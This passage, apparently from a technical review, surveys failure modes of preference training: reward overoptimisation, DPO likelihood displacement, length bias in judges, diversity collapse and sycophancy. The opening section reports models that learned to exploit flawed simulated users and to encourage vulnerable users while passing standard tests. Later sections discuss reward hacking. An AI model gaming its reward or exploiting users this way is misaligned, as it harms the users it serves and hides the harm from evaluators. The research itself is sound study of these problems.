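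Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. The model trained with 2% gameable users, for example, scored the same as before. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged vulnerable users. These tests do not contain the cues that the model learned to respond to, so a good score is weak evidence of how it treats users who show those cues.

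### The limits of a simulated judge

A gold reward model can itself be wrong. On the riddle about holes and water, it scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge, the correct answer, at 0.48, so replacing the right answer with a wrong one counted as an improvement. The gold reward curves therefore describe true quality only to the extent that the gold model's scores reflect it.

Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues took both from the GPT-3 family. When both overrate the same answers, the gold reward does not fall even though a person would see the answers getting worse, so the curves could understate overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, Llama and Qwen, which makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

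Human errors also differ in kind from simulated noise. Aouad and colleagues drew their noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ones. This is more random disagreement than among the trained labellers in the InstructGPT project, where two labellers disagreed on about 27% of pairs. But random errors average out over many comparisons, while a bias that most labellers share, such as a liking for confident answers, does not. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that human labellers sometimes pick an answer that only appears to be what they want, a mistake a simulated judge cannot make when its own scores define quality. They also warn that their formulas may fail for more capable models that can actively manipulate a reward model.

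The simulated users have almost the opposite weakness, since Williams and colleagues built the errors in on purpose. Their booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had a good experience whenever they took the risk. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit such flaws, even when only a small group of users has them, but they don't estimate how common the flaws are. Real users might reward harmful answers less often than simulated users do, or they might reward subtler harms that nobody thought to simulate.

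## Experiments that track answer probabilities during DPO

Researchers can track likelihood displacement using a model's log-probabilities, without a judge. Computing these log-probabilities at several points in training gives a curve for every answer in the dataset.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a small example in which GPT-2 Medium, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on 100 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. The table gives the average log-probabilities.

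| Epoch (pass through the data) | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew elevenfold, but both became less likely, and the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 61. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more training than developers would normally use, but chosen answers also lose probability in ordinary runs.

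*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that preference accuracy (the share of pairs for which training has widened the gap), like the loss, does not show the fall.

### The first reports

Several research groups reported this drop in 2024. According to Razin and colleagues, one early paper, *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues, suggested that pairs whose answers differ by only a few edits cause it. Such pairs arise easily in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by only one number.

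Overlapping gradients are one possible explanation for the problems with these pairs. Suppose both solutions continue with the word "so" after the number. DPO pushes the probability of "so" up after the correct number and down after the wrong one. The two pushes act on much the same weights, so the stronger one determines whether the word becomes more or less likely in both solutions. If "so" has a probability of 0.95 after the correct number and 0.80 after the wrong one, the upward push is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.20, and the word becomes less likely in both. Over a long shared ending, such losses can outweigh the gain at the number itself.

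Near-duplicates also occur outside mathematics. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which different language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. In one pair, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another, both answers are "Female." An identical pair has no effect on training because the two gradients cancel exactly.

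Yang and colleagues also calculated the gradients for UltraFeedback's test pairs, using Llama-3-8B after SFT. In 71.4% of the pairs, the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers had a positive inner product, so lowering the probability of one answer tends to lower the other's too. In about 18%, the overlap was so large that a small DPO step on that pair alone would not have lowered the rejected answer's probability.

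They then compared the model's log-probabilities on the test set before and after training. The average for the chosen answers had fallen there too, although the model had never trained on these pairs. The effect therefore extends beyond the texts in the training data.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that SFT rarely makes chosen answers less likely, and that DPO lowers their probability more if the model has gone through more SFT beforehand. This fits the earlier argument that a model already imitating the chosen answers has little room to move towards them.

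### One prompt and one-word answers

It is hard to see where the lost probability goes when training involves long answers and thousands of prompts, so Razin and colleagues reduced DPO to its simplest case. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which contains a statement and asks whether the model agrees, with a single token as the answer. They picked the chosen and rejected tokens themselves from a set that included "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never".

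They first trained each model for one epoch to output the chosen token, then applied DPO to one randomly selected prompt. They ran each test with ten different prompts. The table shows the chosen token's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, along with notable tokens that became more likely.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Before | Lowest | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
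|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | variant of "no" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

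The variants differ only in capitalisation or in a space before the word, but language models treat them as separate tokens. Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" had the largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, mainly because other variants of "yes" took its place. This change is benign because a user would hardly notice it.

The probability of "No" fell much less in Gemma-2B, but some of it went to "yes" and "Yeah", which reverse the answer. The size of the fall is therefore a poor indicator of harm. The harmful cases differed from the others in that the chosen and rejected words meant nearly the same thing. This matches the earlier theoretical example, in which separating "No" from "Never" favoured "Yes".

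The results were similar when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO. The tests show that displacement can reverse a model's answer even in a tiny problem. We cannot infer from them how often this happens in ordinary training, which uses thousands of preference pairs and answers that are hundreds of tokens long.

### Finding the pairs responsible

Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that pairs with a high CHES score, whose answers have similar internal representations, should cause the largest falls. To test this on real preference data, they computed the score of every pair in the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets. They then took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each.

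The prediction held for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. On UltraFeedback, the subsets ranked in exactly the same order by score and by displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. AlpacaFarm gave similar results.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other measures of similarity, the edit distance that Pal and colleagues had proposed and the inner product of the two answers' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In nearly all the subsets selected with these measures, the average log-probability of the chosen answers rose, and the few falls were small. Edit distance may still matter for mathematical solutions that differ in one digit, but it does not identify the problematic pairs in general preference data.

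The rises also show that DPO does not lower the probability of the chosen answers in every dataset, at least not in short runs on 512 pairs. A minority of pairs may cause much of the fall in a full dataset.

The researchers did not normalise the CHES score for length in this experiment, so the ranking partly sorts pairs by how long the rejected answer is compared with the chosen one. The experiment shows that the score predicts displacement, but not how much of its predictive power comes from similarity of content.

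### Training models to refuse

Instruction-following models often improve under DPO, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general use. They expected it to cause more problems in safety training, where many answers to a harmful request are refusals with slightly different wording.

The researchers started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a test collection called SORRY-Bench, and a separate judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a small reward model chose between answers of the same type. The researchers then trained the models with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

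Training meant to make the models refuse more often lowered their refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rate fell similarly on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so these drops were not a case of developers accepting less caution in exchange for more helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and rejected answers were refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained the model to separate one refusal from another, much like separating "No" from "Never". The chosen refusals became less likely during training, and some of the probability moved to answers that complied with the request. Breaking ties at random instead of with a reward model led to a similar outcome, so the reward model's preferences among refusals were not the cause.

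Razin and colleagues also trained models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop after training on two refusals is more informative, because every chosen answer was an example of the desired behaviour. In the pairs with two non-refusals, even the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request, so those pairs contain no examples of refusing.

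Filtering the training data prevented the drop in refusals. The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, this time adjusted for length. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. After DPO, the models refused more often than before. The small number of pairs does not explain this increase, since training on fewer pairs might be expected only to change a model less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but with larger shares the refusal rate dropped again.

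DPO on the "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, which contain human-labeled answers from many models, also prevented the drop and made the chosen answers more likely. Adding an SFT term to the loss stopped the drop too, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering the data did.

The experiment is the clearest case of displacement harming a model's answers, because the researchers measured both the log-probabilities and the new answers. However, its dataset was unusually narrow. If a developer mixed safety prompts with many other tasks, a smaller share of the pairs would be nearly identical, and the harm might be smaller or harder to detect.

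### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland measured the probabilities of both answers in each pair and of various other answers that resembled the chosen or the rejected one, and found that none of these similar answers became more likely during DPO. They concluded that much of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already most likely under the model, which is called the *squeezing effect*.

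A gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The table shows one large step like this, with a step size of 2, on a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

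Pushing against D, an unlikely token, raises A's logit by 1.4 and B's by only 0.4. A's probability rises by 0.17, but D's was only 0.01 to begin with, so most of the increase comes from B and C, even though neither was pushed against. If a good answer started with B, it would become less than half as likely. Pushing against A, the most likely token, has a much milder effect and raises the probability of all three other tokens.

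Squeezing is therefore strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable and the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained models usually do. In ordinary DPO, both answers often come from people or other models, so the model being trained may assign both a low probability. The model's own answers tend to be more probable, which Ren and Sutherland offer as a reason why DPO works better with them. They also suggest that squeezing may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

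*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tests the explanation by extending the SFT data to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins. The other tracked answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO, as the theory predicts.

The table above leaves out the push in favour of the chosen answer. With one-token answers and fixed hidden embeddings, that push cancels the effect on all other tokens, as Razin and colleagues object. The cancellation is less complete for longer answers, because once the two texts diverge, the upward push applies to tokens that follow the chosen text and the downward push to tokens that follow the rejected text. Only the downward push acts directly at the later positions of the rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated with both pushes and many tokens, and leave a detailed analysis to future work.

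The refusal experiments also fit poorly with squeezing as a general explanation. The models wrote both answers themselves, which should have kept squeezing weak, but the chosen answers still lost probability. The gold pairs, which came from other models, caused no such loss. In that setting, how distinct the two answers were mattered more than which model had written them.

Some authors now treat "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says the squeezing effect is "also known as" likelihood displacement, and traces it to prediction errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, because displacement is an observation, whatever its cause, while squeezing is a proposed mechanism that specifically predicts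 which outputs gain probability.

### Measurements from 2026

Most early reports gave averages over a dataset, which could hide answers whose probability fell and then recovered. Pipano and colleagues instead recorded each chosen answer's log-probability after every epoch while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen answers that had become less likely after the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch.

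That figure depends heavily on the setting. In a second experiment, with the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, 93.72% of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch became less likely again in the second, but only 35.57% did so in all four. The percentages exclude chosen answers whose probability did not fall in the first epoch. Both experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Pipano and colleagues expect full training to behave similarly but did not test it.

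Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, describe three related patterns in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on HH-RLHF:

- In *absolute drift*, the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability while the gap between them widens. The chosen answers lost 11.9 in log-probability and the rejected ones 26.4.
- In *squeezing*, the model's most confident outputs gain at the expense of everything else. Their log-probability rose by 5.9, while that of unrelated answers fell by 27.6.
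- In *valley collapse*, answers that were already very unlikely suffer the steepest falls, because DPO keeps pushing against a rejected answer long after the model has all but stopped producing it.

Unrelated answers, which appeared in none of the preference pairs, fell even further than the rejected ones. A developer who looked only at the gap would have missed this, because the gap widened by 14.5.

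Mouiche and Bahi also repeated the test with extended SFT data. Unrelated answers fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6, which supports the squeezing account, but the chosen answers fell by 12.2, slightly more than before. Making the rejected answers more likely before DPO seems to protect the rest of the distribution, but not necessarily the chosen answers.

The falls varied widely across models on the same dataset.

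| Model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 4.21 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.82 |

Mouiche and Bahi note that size alone does not determine the fall, since the two larger models have about the same number of parameters. LLaMA-7B's chosen answers barely moved, and on UltraFeedback they gained 1.13. But its rejected answers barely moved on HH-RLHF either. The model may be less prone to displacement, or it may have learned less from the pairs by the time training stopped.

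The models in these 2026 measurements date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 8 billion parameters. There is some evidence of falling probabilities in a larger model, since Pipano and colleagues list Nvidia's 2024 technical report on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 340B among the works that document them. No comparable answer-by-answer measurements seem to exist for the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown how strongly the effect occurs in them or whether their developers' training methods avoid it.

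### From dataset answers to the model's own answers

Any one long answer is extremely improbable from the start. The chosen answers in the GPT-2 experiment had an average log-probability of −247, which corresponds to a probability of around $10^{-107}$. The model would never have written such an answer word for word, before or after training. When its log-probability drops to −308, the probability this frees is far too small to matter. The important question is whether similar answers also became less likely, and the log-probability of one text doesn't show this. DPO might have shifted probability from one good wording to another, as when " yes" replaced "Yes", or away from good answers altogether.

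The total log-probability of an answer also doesn't show which tokens became less likely. Suppose the log-probability of a 200-token answer falls by 12. If the loss is spread evenly, each token becomes about 6% less likely, and the model may write in a slightly different style. If the whole loss falls on the first token, that token becomes about 160,000 times less likely, and the model will almost never begin an answer that way. The difference could be decisive for a refusal, because its first few words often determine whether the model complies. Log-probabilities for single tokens would distinguish the two cases, but published experiments mostly report totals or averages.

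These measurements are also limited because researchers compute each token's probability given the preceding words of the dataset answer. When a model writes its own answer, it continues from its own words, so it may never produce the text on which those probabilities depend.

Researchers have to examine a model's outputs to learn what it will write, as Razin and colleagues did with refusals. Pipano and colleagues also had a version of GPT-4 compare summaries from the DPO-trained Llama model with those from its reference model. The DPO-trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while the chosen answers grew steadily less likely. Continued training produced both trends, so they do not show that the drop in probability made the summaries worse.

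The push against rejected answers, which drives much of the fall, may also have benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into a push towards chosen answers and a push away from rejected ones. On data like the training set, the push away had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour. On other kinds of data, it helped shape the model's behaviour later in training, which may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. Weakening that push to keep chosen answers probable could therefore lose some of the benefit DPO gets from training on rejected answers.

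## Comparisons before and after training: longer and less varied answers

Besides tracking log-probabilities, researchers compare the answers a model writes before and after preference training. They have repeatedly found that answers get longer and that different answers to the same prompt become more alike. Neither change is necessarily bad, since a longer answer may contain more information and a model that has stopped making mistakes will vary less. Researchers need further tests to determine whether the changes are desirable.

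### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the chosen answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one less helpful.

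The researchers grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards before and after PPO within each band. If a model had only learned to write longer answers, its reward would not rise within the bands.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
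| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from length. Length may have mattered less on Stack because answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO. Few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length band, so the researchers repeated the test with three times the penalty weight, which held the average length to 120 tokens. Even then, only 15.1% of the gain was not due to length.

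The reward models themselves favoured long answers. Their scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the WebGPT data so that long answers had no advantage. The correlation disappeared, but the new reward model picked the preferred answer in only 52.6% of pairs, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance. The original model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, so an excess of long preferred answers cannot fully explain it.

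In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest for an answer of exactly $L$ tokens, a target set somewhat above the SFT model's average length. Simulated judges then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's.

| Win rate against the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
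| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The judges' preference for long answers cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetition and other easy padding, so the model adds description instead. Rewarding length may therefore have produced some real improvement, but these judges could detect almost no further improvement from the learned reward models.

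The extra length was more useful on some datasets than on others. With rewards rescaled during training, the WebGPT model wrote 128 tokens on average instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO model, so the other hundred tokens had hardly any value to the judges. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers from 94 tokens to 82, and the model won only 41%. That model had also gained less reward, so its losses may not be due to length alone.

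### DPO goes far beyond the lengths in its data

DPO lengthens answers too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Chosen answers were only 5 to 8% longer than rejected ones, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

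Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the longer answers in DPO's implicit reward. This reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30 to 46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. They concluded that DPO extends a weak preference for length to answers unlike any in the data, much as a reward model can.

Part of that relation is arithmetic, though, because the implicit reward adds up a log ratio for every token. When the trained model writes the text, the average log ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have more implicit reward even if training has created no preference for length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the problem to the loss itself, which it proves is sensitive to the lengths of the two answers. A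 modified loss shortened outputs by 10 to 40% and improved performance.

Weaker models seem to rely more on length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained much more of the implicit reward in Pythia-1B than in the versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length also explained more when the model stayed close to its reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, first learns the simplest feature of the preferred answers.

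To counter the effect, Park and colleagues subtract α for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result is a loss with one additional term:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

If the chosen answer is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the labeller's choice, so the model learns less from the pair. With α = 0.01, the value used for dialogue, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer has a gradient weight of 0.27 at the start of training, instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73, about 2.7 times as large.

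Models trained with this loss gave answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. At the same β, win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The paper's larger gains, close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, come from comparing a regularised model with a small β to an ordinary model with β = 0.5 whose answers had the same average length. These gains therefore reflect stronger optimisation, which the length term allowed without making answers longer.

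Length may also explain why DPO often seems to stop improving early. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. The regularised model improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO. Its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Park and colleagues think that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

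DPO also exploits features other than length. The summarisation models of Rafailov and colleagues still overoptimised with the length correction, perhaps more than without it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting for one bias redirects optimisation pressure to others.

Recent reward models may instead favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, with some solutions rewritten to be at least two to three times longer. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise, with the widest gap being 81.2% against 56.2%. Developers may have overcorrected for length bias, or the newer models may rightly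 penalize padding, since the rewriting added words without changing the answer. A survey from the following month, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), still describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

### Judges that favour long answers

Automatic judges long hid this problem because they also preferred longer answers. Park and colleagues cite a test in which models with 13 billion parameters competed against an OpenAI model. The models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers.

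AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, asks a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its designers did not control for length at first, because human raters had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) then measured how easily a developer could exploit the lack of length control. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. When they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, it scored 22.9%.

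Their correction estimates how the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\text{quality}+\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s)+\text{difficulty}\Big)$$

Here Δ is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term allows for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

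Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.5, φ = 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, its raw win rate is 56%, because $-0.5+\tanh(1)=0.26$. Without the length term, its win rate is 38%, so it seemed better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by shortening the answers on which a model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and correct for them. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalize large values of φ slightly, so that the regression attributes such losses to the quality term first.

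With the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the verbose and concise instructions. The models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had optimised for the judge's bias. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters can reward length too, so the improvement suggests that the automatic judge had rewarded length more than they did. The evidence for this is modest, since the comparison covers 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07.

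The correction cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so if an answer wins because it contains more information, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length. Still, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a similar adjustment, removing the part of the reward explained by length, raised the average result of 33 reward models on a standard test by 3.11 points.

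### Less varied answers

To measure variety, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, had models with 7 billion parameters write 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They counted distinct word sequences, measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, and checked how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other. On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT model's. The rate of contradictions did not differ meaningfully between the two models. Judges preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's.

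Summaries of *different* posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model were using one style for all of them. Selecting the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not reduce variety on the first two measures, so the reward model alone cannot be responsible. A larger KL penalty reduced variety further. This is surprising, because the exact RLHF optimum approaches the reference model as the penalty grows. Some of the loss may therefore come from PPO training and not from the objective.

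Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues think the measures work better on short texts, and the RLHF model's longer answers also make the comparison harder.

### Preference collapse

Training can make a model's answers less varied even if the reward is exactly right. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the model almost completely ignores minority preferences.

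Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of labellers prefer "coffee" to "tea". Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfect reward model scores coffee higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. Training to the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of suggesting coffee by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the model then suggests coffee.

| Reference model suggests coffee | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
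|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% of the time | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

The model matches the labellers only when β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split. If the reference model is not evenly split, the trained model keeps much of its bias at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it almost never suggests tea. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05, at which an evenly split model would end up suggesting coffee 99.97% of the time if training reached the optimum. This happens because maximising average reward favours the answer with the higher score, however small its lead. It is not reward hacking, because the proxy and gold rewards are the same.

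When 60% of labellers prefer one answer, whether the model should always give it depends on why they disagreed. If they were comparing a correct date with a wrong one and 40% made a mistake, the model should give the correct date every time. If they were expressing a taste or a political opinion, always giving the majority answer leaves out the views of the other 40%. The reward model receives the same number in both cases. Labellers also compare answers in pairs and never see 16 side by side, so they can't express a preference for variety.

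Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The optimum then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which restores the 60/40 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Applied to all possible text, this rule could give much of the probability to the many meaningless strings, so in practice they apply it only to responses that resemble natural language. This version reduced the KL divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. These figures measure agreement with the reward model, which may not represent people's preferences accurately.

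### Removing mistakes or removing alternatives

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how varied answers were at each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning on average. One line of models, Think, learned to reason step by step from the outputs of two other models. The other, Instruct, started from the Think model produced by supervised fine-tuning and learned from a broader mix of sources. Both lines ended with reinforcement learning that used automatically checkable rewards instead of human preferences.

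| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Remaining | 38% | 34% |

SFT removed the most variety in both lines. A reader who compared only the base and finished models would wrongly attribute that loss to preference training. DPO had a larger effect in Instruct, where SFT had left more variety to remove.

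On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety again using only correct answers, to see how much of the earlier loss came from eliminating mistakes. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained. The figure was 57 to 64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions with strict format rules, which means that much of the loss on those tasks occurred among correct answers.

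Narrowing can also reinforce a mistake. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception. Answers to questions about contested values lost more variety than most, with a 78% drop in the Think line. The measurements don't show which viewpoints disappeared. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) address this problem by comparing the variation within each simulated person with the variation across a simulated population. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes their results.

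In creative writing, the 16 stories for a prompt amounted to 6.9 effectively different stories before training and about 2.6 afterwards, even though their wording became more varied. An automatic judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Each comparison used only one story from each model, so the judge's preferences could not reflect how similar a model's stories were to each other.

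## Studies of human judgement: preferring agreement and convincing errors

Language models judged the answers in most of the experiments described so far. When people judge the answers instead, researchers can check whether a reward model's scores still match the preferences of the labellers whose choices it was trained on, and measure how often people prefer a wrong answer.

### Ratings of overoptimised summaries

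Stiennon and colleagues saw human ratings rise and then fall in 2020, two years before Gao and colleagues plotted the same pattern with a simulated judge. Stiennon's team used PPO to train several summarisation models against one reward model, giving each model a different penalty weight. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those by Reddit users.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred them less often, even though the reward model predicted the opposite, and its predictions eventually became anti-correlated with the labellers' choices. By then, one of the models had reached a KL divergence of 250. The experiment used an early version of the reward model, and the project's finished model did not decline in the same way. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time,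 even after a correction for length.

The labellers were a good standard for this task because the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens and were easy to check against the post. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

The reward model also had a bias toward longer summaries that the labellers only partly shared. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time and the reward model 82.8%. When the edits shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model 62.6%. Errors of this kind lie in the reward model, so more human comparisons could help correct them.

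### What human choices reward

Errors in the labels themselves are harder to correct. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for them in 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

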